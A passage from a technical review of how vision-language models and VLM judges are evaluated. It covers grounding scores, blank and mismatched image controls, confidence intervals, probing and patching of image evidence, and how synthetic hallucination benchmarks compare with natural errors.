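| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.62–0.79 |
| InternVL3-8B, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.48–0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.65 |
| InternVL3-8B, MathVista | 16 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.33–0.77 |
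| Llama-3.2-Vision, ChartQA | 100 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.41–0.61 |

Only the first two detection rates are clearly above 0.5. In the other four cases, the judge may well use the image, but these numbers don't establish it.

A better threshold is the same judge's detection rate in a text-only run. A judge that can't see the image may give both versions the same score, which counts as no detection. On ChartQA, the text-only detection rates of the five open-weight judges ranged from 0% to 51%. Llama-3.2-Vision's detection rate with the image was 51%, which would be strong evidence that it uses the image if its text-only rate was near 0%, but not if that rate was near 51%, because the image would then have made no difference.

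On ScienceQA, Llama-3.2-Vision caught every injected error but scored zero for grounding. The formula gives an edit-miss rate of 1.00, which suggests that the judge missed every edit. But the judge's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit. Its verdict hardly ever changed because the score rarely crossed the cutoff between accepting and rejecting. A tester should therefore keep the raw scores as well as the verdicts.

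In the clearest of the six cases, Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, the detection rate also seems to be a poor measure of how often the judge reads the image correctly. When the researchers asked four of the open-weight judges to report the disputed detail directly, Llama-3.2-Vision's accuracy on this dataset was 0.86 below its detection rate, which implies that it was right only about 14% of the time. It probably does use the image, though, because text-only detection rates on ScienceQA never exceeded 64%.

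### Blank images and wrong images

Khanbayov and Kurban also replaced each image with a blank one or with the image from another item. The table shows how often verdicts changed:

| Judges | Blank image (%) | Mismatched image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four proprietary models | 77 | 57 |
| Four open-weight generalist models | 24 | 41 |

The proprietary judge models reacted more to having no image than to having the wrong one. Khanbayov and Kurban think the models were responding to whether an image was present, rather than to its content. A tester who used only blank images would conclude that these models depend heavily on what the images show.

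The pattern doesn't hold for every proprietary model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows it most strongly, changing its verdict 90% of the time with blank images and 33% with mismatched ones, but GPT-4o changed its verdict slightly more often with mismatched images (67%) than with blank ones (60%). A high rate of changes with blank images can also be reasonable, since a judge should probably reject a claim about a bar chart if the image is blank.

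Swapping the image may also leave the correct answer unchanged, as often happens with yes-or-no questions. Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest average grounding score in the study, but on HallusionBench it changed only 30% of its verdicts when given a mismatched image. A tester should therefore count only swaps that change the correct answer, or report those swaps separately, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with X-rays.

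A mismatched image can also lower scores more than a missing one, as it did in Caglayan and colleagues' translation test. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models that rated the concreteness of words were generally less accurate with a photograph that didn't match the word than with a white image or no image.

According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), blank images are unfamiliar inputs because training data never contain absent or mismatched images. Models can respond by refusing to answer, and these refusals can look like changed decisions. One model in de Curtò and colleagues' study gave no usable answer for 54 of 144 grey images, compared with 1 of 144 real ones. The difference between grey and real images was highly significant when the researchers counted every output, but it disappeared when they compared only the decisions.

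Across the nine judges, the average reaction to a blank image had a correlation of 0.54 with the average grounding score. That may sound like a moderate relationship, but nine judges are too few to establish one. The usual way to get an interval is to transform the correlation to a scale where its error is roughly normal:

½ × ln[(1 + 0.54) / (1 − 0.54)] = 0.604

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.408, so the 95% interval is 0.604 ± 0.800, or −0.196 to 1.404. Converting back gives correlations from about −0.2 to 0.9. The data are therefore compatible with a weak negative relationship, no relationship or a very strong positive one.

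### Edits that fail and text that leaks

An edit that doesn't change the correct answer makes every judge look worse. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to recolour objects in photographs from a fifth dataset, GQA, and reviewed the results by hand. After seven rounds of fixes, only 70% of the edits were valid. A perfect judge's grounding score would then be only about 0.70, because its verdict should stay the same on the other 30%. The researchers had set a minimum of 95% in advance, so they dropped the dataset.

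Of the 30 failed edits, 16 had a new colour that people couldn't see, 7 left a second object of the same kind in the scene, and 7 didn't look like a change to the named object. A tester could catch most of these by asking people to compare the two images before giving them to any model.

Automatic checks can help with larger sets. *SafetyPairs* (2025) generates about five yes-or-no questions per edit about what should and shouldn't have changed, and rejects the edit if a model's answers don't match the expected ones. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) measures how much the picture changed inside and outside the intended area. A checking model may miss the same details as the models under test, so some human checks are still worthwhile.

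Editing software can also leave traces that a judge reacts to. Khanbayov and Kurban controlled for this by applying the same kind of edit to an irrelevant part of the image. For the eight older judges, using this control instead of the harmless re-encoding changed the grounding score by 0.025 on average and by at most about 0.12. Another option is to have the editing software reproduce the image unchanged, as in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026).

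The ScienceQA items had the opposite problem, because the text gave away the error. Each item shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for its capital. Judges without the map detected almost every injected error, and it took several attempts to find out why:

1. The reasoning named the highlighted state, so a judge could notice the wrong capital from general knowledge. The researchers removed the name.
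2. The question also named the state. They removed that too, and the detection rate stayed near 100%.
3. The false capital was almost never one of the question's answer options, so a judge could rule it out without any geography. They kept only items where it was one of the options.

This reduced the dataset from 48 items to 22, and text-only detection fell to between 36% and 64%. Without the text-only run, the researchers would have mistaken the original results for excellent visual reading.

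### Predictions that didn't hold

If judges miss edits because the edits are hard to see, larger edits should produce higher grounding scores. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with ChartQA by changing a bar's height by different amounts. For three of four judges, the scores stayed flat or fell as the edits grew. The fourth had a statistically significant trend, but its scores varied by only 0.027 in total. So the formula may show how many edits judges miss, but there's little evidence that they miss them because the edits are hard to see.

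Neither measure reliably predicted how well a judge picks the best of several answers. Judges with higher detection rates tended to choose wrong answers more often on ChartQA (a rank correlation of 0.60) but less often on ScienceQA (−0.66). Neither correlation was statistically significant with eight judges. VisualPRM-8B, which has the second-highest average grounding score, chose a wrong answer on 42% of the ChartQA items, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose one on about a tenth despite its low grounding score. A high grounding score is therefore not enough reason to trust a judge to select answers.

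### Pairs, seeds and intervals

A tester who compares two conditions should compare them item by item. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right with intact captions and 148 right with damaged ones, a drop of 6 points. If we treat these as two unrelated samples, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the drop could be chance. But suppose the damage turned 16 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, and left the other 180 results unchanged. The standard error of the paired difference is then:

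√[(20/200 − 0.06²) / 200] = 0.022

This gives a margin of about 4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra data. The variance falls because the same items tend to be easy or hard in both conditions.

Random damage adds another source of variation, so each item needs several noise seeds. Giving every model the same damaged versions keeps the comparison paired. The tester should average the seeds for each item first and then calculate the standard error across items. With *N* items and *K* seeds per item:

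variance of the average = (variance between items + variance between seeds / *K*) / *N*

Miller derives this formula for repeated answers to the same question, but it also applies to independent noise seeds. In his example, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between repeated answers. Going from one answer per question to four halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few seeds, it's usually better to add items than more seeds.

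Treating 200 items with five seeds each as 1,000 independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow. So would treating several questions about one image as independent. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) uses a sound procedure for images. It averages the seeds for each item, then resamples whole images with all their items.

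Averaging repeated runs can make a test much more sensitive. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions and models that score around 50%, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one that also averages repeated runs 2 to 4 (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most probable answer, isn't a good substitute for repeated runs. Miller points out that this can turn random variation between answers into variation between questions, which averaging can't remove. It also doesn't guarantee identical answers, as de Curtò and colleagues found with models they accessed online. Khanbayov and Kurban didn't run any condition twice, so some of the changes they attribute to harmless re-encoding may be random.

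Small samples need a different kind of interval because the usual one, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when every result is the same. Resampling has the same flaw. Khanbayov and Kurban's interval for Llama-3.2-Vision's grounding score on ScienceQA runs from 0.00 to 0.00, which suggests certainty despite a sample of only 22 items. Wilson's method instead gives 0% to 15% for the share of verdicts that change after the edit. It also helps when checking the edits themselves. People found all 50 of the ChartQA edits they inspected valid, but the Wilson interval for the share of valid edits runs from 93% to 100%, so a few of the remaining edits could still be faulty.

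Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks to compare ways of calculating intervals. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian interval for a single accuracy, and a paired Bayesian method for comparing two models on a small set of shared items.

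A study with many models and datasets will also produce some significant results by chance. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether each of their 36 grounding scores differed from zero. Twenty-six were significant at the 5% level, and 23 of those remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The other three came from the two small datasets.

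## Whether the image was misread or read and overruled

A model that calls a red bus blue after reading a false caption may never have extracted the colour from the photograph, so the caption was its only evidence, or it may have extracted "red" and still given the caption's answer. Better vision would help only in the first case.

Adding noise often can't distinguish a model that misread the image from one that read it and overruled it. If a tester blurs the photograph, both models keep answering "blue". If the tester scrambles the caption, both may switch to "red", one because it encoded the colour and the other because its prior for buses is red. The weighting model has the same limit, because it estimates image evidence from output probabilities. A low estimate could mean that the tested model never encoded the colour, or that it did but the information didn't reach the output.

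Asking the question without the caption helps show whether the model misread the image or read it and overruled it. If the model reliably names the right colour, and not just from its prior, it can extract the colour from the image. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the prior may have overruled the image. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model extracts the colour when the caption is present. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most current models the image comes before the text and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The caption therefore can't change the image tokens, but it can change what later tokens take from them.

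### Probing and patching

A language model passes its token vectors through a stack of layers, and the updated vectors from each layer are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from these activations. For example, a tester could run a model on 2,000 captioned photographs of buses, save the activations from layer 10, train a probe to predict the bus's colour on 1,600 of them and test it on the other 400. If the probe does well, layer 10 encodes the colour or something closely correlated with it. The captions have to vary independently of the photographs, because if every red bus came with a "blue" caption, the probe could learn to output "red" by detecting the word "blue".

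A probe can find information in a model without showing that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore it. The probe may also miss information that is present if it is too simple or attached to the wrong layer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) checks for weak probes by also testing them on images where the model does respond to changes. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on those images, so a general weakness of the probes can't explain a lower score on others.

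A gap between what a probe finds and what a model answers can also have a shallow cause, such as a bias toward answering "yes". *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that if recalibrating the outputs closes the gap, the gap isn't evidence of a deeper failure.

Patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether they affect the answer. The tester runs the model on an image of a red bus and then on an image of a green one, with the same text. The tester then repeats the red run with some activations replaced by those from the green run. If the answer changes to "green", those activations carry colour information that the rest of the model can use.

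A related method, ablation, removes a component's contribution. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as a test of whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour and ablation as a test of whether it is necessary. Both methods put the model in an artificial state, so it may respond in ways it normally wouldn't.

### When the caption and the image disagree

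Hua and colleagues used probes to find out why models have trouble reporting one source when the other contradicts it. Each question offered five options, including the image's label and the caption's. Most wrong answers gave the other source's label. When InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision reported the image's label instead of the caption's, they had probably read the caption but overruled it, since a one-line caption is easy for a language model to read.

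The researchers trained one probe to recover the image's label and another to recover the caption's. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, both probes were very accurate after the early layers in all four models, whichever source the question asked about. A third probe, which predicted whether the image and caption agreed, was almost always right in the final layers. So the models encoded both labels and the conflict between them, at least for these easily distinguished objects.

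Hua and colleagues then grouped similar activations and checked whether the groups matched the image labels or the caption labels. For Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, the groups matched whichever source the question asked about, and the model reported the image correctly 91.7% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the groups matched the caption even when the question was about the image, and accuracy was 31.4%. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may be part of the reason.

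Across models, datasets and questions, the difference between the two matches had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. This is less informative than it seems because the researchers used last-layer activations, which almost directly determine the next word.

They also changed the output of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Multiplying one head's output by ten raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 47.5%, so the model could have answered some of the questions it got wrong. But the same change lowered its accuracy at reporting captions on Pascal VOC from 86.0% to 55.0%, so this head shifts the model towards the image even when the question is about the caption.

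### Blue bananas

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that models read the image and then overrule it. The study tested ten models on 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and asked for the object's colour. There was no false caption, so the image conflicted only with the models' prior expectation of the colour (yellow for the banana).

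They compared the cases where a model favoured the visible colour with those where it favoured the usual one:

- **Distance between activations:** They measured how far the activations for the recoloured picture were from those for the normal one. The average distance when the model favoured the visible colour was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance when it favoured the usual one.
- **Probes:** A tenth of the way through the layers, probes for the visual attribute had an AUC of at least 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the two groups.

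The researchers conclude that the models detect the colour but don't base their answers on it. They then tested nine models on 100 items each, inserting activations from the normal picture into the run with the recoloured one. Replacing the activations of all tokens switched 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image-token activations had nearly the same effect in most models, and replacing only the text-token activations switched at most 2% of answers.

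The patching results show that the models use their image tokens, but not why the models fail. The inserted activations came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" then matched the image. The experiment also counted switches away from "blue", which can happen only when the model's original answer was correct. When the researchers tried to correct errors by pushing activations in the direction of recoloured images, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points.

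The comparison between successes and failures is also open to doubt. A probe might detect that a banana has an unusual colour without identifying it as blue, and the researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. Some correct answers may also have been counted as failures. InternVL2 was counted as failing on 212 of the 493 items (43%), but in the correction experiment it was right on 83.6% of 293 items from the same set before any correction. The two experiments probably define success differently. If many of the "failures" were correct answers, we would expect the model to encode the colour equally well in both groups.

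### Evidence that models also misread images

Models may encode an unusual colour more reliably than finer details. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* tested counting with edited images, such as an ostrich with three legs. When Qwen2.5-VL wrongly gave the usual count, a probe found strong evidence of the true count in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In the other cases, the model may have misread the image, although the probe could have missed some evidence.

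Veikherman and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions about colour, material and shape in over 6,000 photographs. They found evidence of the right answer inside the model in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

A probe can also find evidence that isn't there, so the researchers calculated a lower bound on how often evidence was present. For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. If the probe finds nothing in at least a fraction *q* of the cases where evidence is missing, then evidence is missing in at most 15.6% / *q* of errors. The researchers estimated *q* by adding noise to the object and measuring how often the probe then found nothing. Their published bound implies a *q* of about 0.69, so evidence is missing in at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and present in at least 77.5%. For Qwen, evidence is present in at least 61.0% of errors.

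This calculation assumes that noise doesn't make the probe indicate missing evidence more often than a real failure to encode would. That could be wrong if the probe's colour predictions depend partly on the type of object, because noise hides the object type too.

Even if the bounds hold, the model may have left evidence unused because it attended to the wrong object, rather than because a prior or a caption overrode the evidence. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the right object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the probe's diagnosis, but most of the errors remained.

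*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found more basic visual failures when it labelled the errors of 28 models on scientific images. The median share of errors due to limited visual precision was 33.4%, compared with 21.5% for prior knowledge overriding the image. These labels are based on the models' responses, so they are weaker evidence about what the models encoded.

Information can also get lost between the vision encoder and the language model. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found that a vision-language model can fail to recognise a concept that both parts represent, if the concept was missing from the paired images and text used in fine-tuning. A probe on the vision encoder alone would miss this failure. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore probes the encoder and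 the language model separately.

Models do not usually answer from the prior, either. Lietzow and colleagues used the same collection of recoloured objects but asked what colour the object usually is. Five models were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, mostly because they reported the colour in the picture. On items where a model could answer questions about both the usual and the visible colour, removing 2.5–4.8% of its attention heads switched 68–96% of its answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but changed at most 7.5% of its answers about the visible colour. These models seem to rely on the image by default, and they need a few heads to override it.

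### False counts in the prompt

The conflict in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Rudman and colleagues, is closer to the false caption. The researchers first asked three 7B models how many objects were in an image and kept only the images each model counted correctly. They then asked the models to describe the objects, using a prompt that overstated the number, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three.

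The models repeated the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases when the image showed two to four objects, and in 80–90% when it showed more. They were also less confident in their original counts for the images with more objects.

To find the cause, Rudman and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head with its average and checked whether the true count returned. They then ablated the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models:

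| Model | False count, before (%) | False count, after (%) | True count, before (%) | True count, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. The researchers had selected their heads using counts, but ablating those heads also helped with false colours. LLaVA-OneVision went from giving the right colour in 1% of cases to 79%, and Janus-Pro from 15% to 45%.

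This is better evidence of overruling than the banana experiment, because it starts with images whose objects the models can count and recovers the true count while the false number is still in the prompt. But "overruled" may suggest too much deliberation. Many of the heads are in the first layer, so the model seems to start copying the number before it has done much with the image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL are built on the same language model and share half of their ten most influential heads, which suggests that the copying comes from the language model.

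The ablation also increased attention to the image, by 12 percentage points in one layer of LLaVA-OneVision. The model may therefore have extracted the count only after the intervention.

### Noise, black and white images in patching

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) show how an intervention can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. They tested whether Qwen3-VL-4B answers by taking visual information directly from the image tokens or by first moving it into the question tokens.

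In one test, they used two real images with different correct answers. They copied the question's activations from one run into the other and left the image tokens alone. In another test, they copied these activations into a run where the image was random noise, all black or all white. These are the results on natural images:

| Task | Follows the copied activations, real image (%) | Correct, noise image (%) | Correct, black image (%) | Correct, white image (%) |
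|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3 | 81.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Relating two objects' positions | 91.4 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| Locating one object | 89.9 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 96.1 |

Using noise, black or white makes little difference on the two position tasks. It changes the object-naming score by about 10 points, but all three lead to the same conclusion, that the question's activations contain enough information to name the object.

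When the image tokens come from a real image of a different object, the model almost always names that object, and the copied activations have little effect on its answer. Testing with only blank or noisy images would therefore wrongly suggest that the model normally names objects through the question's tokens, when it seems to use that route only as a fallback.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to the image tokens, accuracy at naming objects didn't fall, even though the model normally uses this route. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' finding that text tokens had almost no effect on colour answers fits this pattern but may not hold for questions about position.

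### Working out which failure occurred

A tester can combine these methods in four steps:

1. **Ask the question with the image alone.** If the answer is wrong, crop the image to the object and ask again. In *DO-Bench* (2026), cropping made models less likely to deny that an object was present, even when the prompt pushed them towards denying it. An error that disappears after cropping points to trouble finding or resolving the object.
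2. **Add the false caption, and separately an irrelevant one.** *Prior Directions* (2026) counted only items that models got right without any cue. Misleading cues then cost them 4.1–33.5% of these answers and irrelevant cues 1.5–3.7%, so most of the larger losses came from what the misleading cues meant.
3. **Probe the run that has the false caption.** Test the vision encoder and the language model separately, and check that each probe works on images the model answers correctly.
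4. **Intervene in the same run.** Replace the image tokens' activations with those from another real photograph, such as a green bus, and measure the log-odds of green against red. If they shift, information from the image reaches the output even if the model still answers "blue". If they don't, the model may have failed to perceive the difference. Then ablate heads that copy from the text and check whether "red" returns.

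For items where the model gives the caption's answer, the results point to different failures:

| Image alone | Internal test with the false caption | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Probes find the fact in neither part, but work on other images | The model misread the image |
| Wrong | Only the vision encoder's probe finds the fact | The fact was lost on the way to the language model |
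| Wrong, and gives the usual answer | Both probes find the fact, and image patching shifts the log-odds | The prior overrules the image even without a caption |
| Right | The language model's probe finds the fact, and weakening the text restores the image answer | The model read the image and the caption overruled it |
| Right | The probe finds the fact, but neither intervention has an effect | The model encodes the fact but doesn't use it, or the interventions missed the route it uses |
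| Right | The language model's probe finds the fact only without the caption | The caption interferes with extracting the fact |

Testers usually can't inspect a proprietary model's activations, so they have to stop after the second step. The model's written reasoning sometimes offers a clue. *HumanSightBench* (2026) examined the reasoning of leading models, including GPT-6-Astra, and describes cases where a model notices a misspelled word and then answers with the corrected spelling. The model had evidently read the letters in those cases, but the researchers caution that a few examples don't show how often this happens.

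## Whether synthetic corruption stands in for real hallucination

A tester can make a model call a red bus blue by giving it a false caption. People who use these models usually want to know how often a model invents things when nobody has tampered with its input. A tester needs evidence before concluding that a model that fails under injected noise will also hallucinate in ordinary use.

If a share *q* of the texts a model receives in use are wrong, then:

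error rate in use = *q* × error rate with wrong text + (1 − *q*) × error rate without wrong text

A test with false captions measures only how often a model errs when the caption is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of captions are wrong, and that a model errs 60% of the time with a wrong caption and 10% of the time without one. Its overall error rate is 1.2% + 9.8% = 11%, and almost nine in ten of its errors occur without a wrong caption. If training stopped the model from following false captions, so that it erred 10% of the time either way, its overall error rate would fall only to 10%.

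A noise test can therefore be informative about ordinary use if wrong text is common there, or if the models that do badly with wrong text are also the ones that do badly without it. Researchers can check the second condition by comparing models.

### Where a benchmark's errors come from

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort benchmarks for detecting hallucinations in text by how the errors arose. Natural benchmarks collect model outputs from the intended task and label the errors afterwards. Semi-natural benchmarks also use models' own errors, but set up conditions to produce more of them. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the passage a model needs to answer the question. Synthetic benchmarks insert errors into the text or construct misleading evidence directly.

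Semi-natural tests of vision-language models can induce hallucinations by changing only the prompt. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), more forceful prompts generally made models hallucinate more often, although InternVL2.5-8B's rate barely changed across five tones.

In a test with corrupted captions, the wrong colour in the caption is a synthetic error, because a procedure put it there, but the answer "blue" is closer to a semi-natural error, because the model produced it. Belikova and Rykov would probably call the whole test synthetic, since they put a benchmark with counterfactual passages in that group. The distinction matters because most research on synthetic errors concerns detectors, which check finished text for mistakes, and so provides only indirect evidence about models that receive corrupted text as context.

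The way researchers build a benchmark also determines its mix of errors. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, created 32,577 false English translations of Sinhala sentences. They planned to start 80% of them by having a translation model rewrite the correct English with high randomness, but their filter rejected almost two thirds of the rewrites as too close to the original. Other methods made up the difference, and replacing a word with its antonym became the most common starting method, at 39%, while changing a number accounted for only 3%. These shares depend on the filter and on which sentences contained numbers, not on how often translation systems confuse opposites or get numbers wrong.

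The mix of error types in a benchmark can change a detector's score a lot. Suppose a detector catches 95% of wrong objects and 60% of wrong numbers. It would catch 88% of the errors in a benchmark with 80% wrong objects and 20% wrong numbers, but only 67% if the shares were reversed.

### How natural errors differ

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest collection of natural errors in image captions. Ten models described images, and people labelled each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. The benchmark, which also covers AI-generated images, has about 104,300 sentences labelled correct or incorrect, of which 16,800 are incorrect. The error rate was 26.6% for ShareGPT, an older captioning model, and 6.5% for GPT-5. For many of the models, the most common errors were in attributes such as colour and texture, whereas the errors in FOIL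 are all wrong nouns.

Natural errors tend to be fluent and plausible. Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image, which reduces the picture's influence, and measured the probability that a large Llama-4 model assigned to the sentence. The incorrect sentences received higher probabilities than the correct ones. This may be because real scenes contain unusual details, while a model that is uncertain about an image writes something typical.

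Random word replacement produces text like "A kitchen bus with ran passengers", which is much less likely than the original caption, so a detector could reject it without using the image. Rejecting the less likely text would do worse than chance on natural errors that are more likely than the correct caption. Models that receive the text as context may also treat the broken grammar as a sign of corruption, which a natural error wouldn't give them.

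Errors written by a good language model can be implausible too. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) asked GPT-4o to add unsupported facts to text from a travel company. One summary of a customer support conversation described the price of a booking as "roughly equivalent to the cost of a new iPhone 14". A summarising model is unlikely to make that mistake without being asked to.

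Natural errors also seem to follow common associations between objects. The likelihood result doesn't test this directly, but in *Seeing without Looking*, models often still reported an object after an image editor had replaced it, presumably because the surroundings suggested it. A word drawn at random from a vocabulary has no such connection to the scene.

Most importantly for tests with corrupted captions, natural errors often arise with no misleading text present. Saito and colleagues gave the captioning models only an image and a request such as "Describe the image in detail", so the models had no false caption to copy. The models' language priors could still have caused some of the errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* separates these cases by replacing the image with a blank one and checking whether the model still produces the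 same word. If it does, the paper counts the hallucination as language-based. Detection methods that use a model's internal signals were competitive mostly because of these language-based cases, and didn't necessarily have the same advantage on the rest. A detector's score on one kind of natural error may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on another.

A model's natural errors also reflect its own weaknesses. Saito and colleagues asked models to rate how well each sentence matched its image. They scored the ratings by AUC, the probability that a random correct sentence is rated higher than a random incorrect one. On ShareGPT's captions, Gemini-3-Pro had an AUC of 0.85 and GPT-4o had 0.76. On GPT-4o's captions, Gemini-3-Pro had 0.81 but GPT-4o had only 0.58. GPT-4o probably rated its own errors highly for the same reasons it made them. Random replacements aren't adapted to any model,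 so they can miss the errors a model is worst at detecting.

### Whether synthetic errors are easier to detect

Saito and colleagues also compared the same detectors on older benchmarks. FOIL's errors are synthetic, and so are those in SugarCrepe, which a language model wrote. M-HalDetect contains natural errors by InstructBLIP, a model from 2023. These are the AUCs:

| Detector | FOIL | SugarCrepe | InstructBLIP's errors | ShareGPT's errors | GPT-4o's errors |
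|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Every detector did better on the synthetic errors than on any of the natural ones. But performance fell more between InstructBLIP's errors and GPT-4o's than between FOIL's and InstructBLIP's, so natural errors from an old model can also overstate how well a detector would do on a current model's output. Caption length may explain part of the gap between synthetic and natural errors, since FOIL's sentences average about 12 words and the natural ones about 18.

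### Training on synthetic errors

If synthetic errors are similar enough to natural ones, training a detector on synthetic errors should make it better at detecting natural ones. Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) tested this on M-HalDetect in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*. They took about 122,000 answers to questions about images and removed the phrases that referred to visible things. They then used T5, a small language model without access to the images, to fill most of the gaps with something else.

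They then examined 50 samples of the new phrases:

- 66% were real errors, which fitted the text but not the image.
- 18% were vaguer than the original phrase, but not clearly false.
- 10% meant the same as the original.
- 6% had other faults, such as words that don't exist.

About a third of the injected "errors" were therefore not clear errors, yet training on them helped when there were few human-labelled examples. The detectors had to mark the false parts of each response and were scored by F1, out of 100. With 500 human-labelled examples, a detector based on LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 17.98, or 25.30 if it first trained on the synthetic errors. With 10,000 human-labelled examples, it scored 31.52 either way.

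Whitehead and colleagues also tried filling the same gaps with one to five random words. This worked noticeably worse than T5's phrases when they had few human-labelled examples. The detector apparently learned more about natural errors from plausible errors than from random words.

The order of training mattered even more. Mixing the synthetic examples with the human-labelled ones, instead of training on the synthetic ones first, gave the detector a score of 11.75 with 500 human-labelled examples and 19.07 with 10,000. It would have scored higher without any synthetic errors. So the synthetic errors helped prepare the detector to learn from natural ones, but were a poor substitute for them.

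Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine synthetic and natural errors in *HalluScope*. They had Gemini-3-Pro insert errors into a model's correct answers and mark the existing errors in its wrong answers. They argue that the model's own errors are more realistic. Their detectors improved greatly after training on nearly 30,000 examples, but the results don't show how much each kind of error contributed.

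### When a detector meets real errors

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of hallucination, in which image restoration models can add anatomy that isn't there when they sharpen a poor scan. They generated such errors in brain scans and trained a detector on them. One type of error contradicts the original poor scan, while the other is consistent with it but still false, so it's harder to catch.

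They then tested the detector on 300 outputs of real restoration models, which they had labelled by hand. They also tested measures that compare a restored image with the true one. PSNR compares pixels, and SHAFE, their own measure, compares features from a pretrained vision model. These are the AUCs:

| Method | Synthetic, contradicts the scan | Synthetic, consistent with the scan | Real errors |
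|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The detector's score dropped from 0.91 to 0.73, but it scored 0.77 on the harder type of synthetic error. If most real errors are of that type, the comparable drop is only about 0.04. We can't tell how much of the drop is due to error type without knowing the mix of real errors.

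The three versions of SHAFE show more clearly that synthetic errors can rank methods in the wrong order, even when some of the methods transfer well. The ResNet50 version scored best on the first type of synthetic error but did no better than PSNR on real errors. The DINOv3 version scored worst on that type but was the best on real errors.

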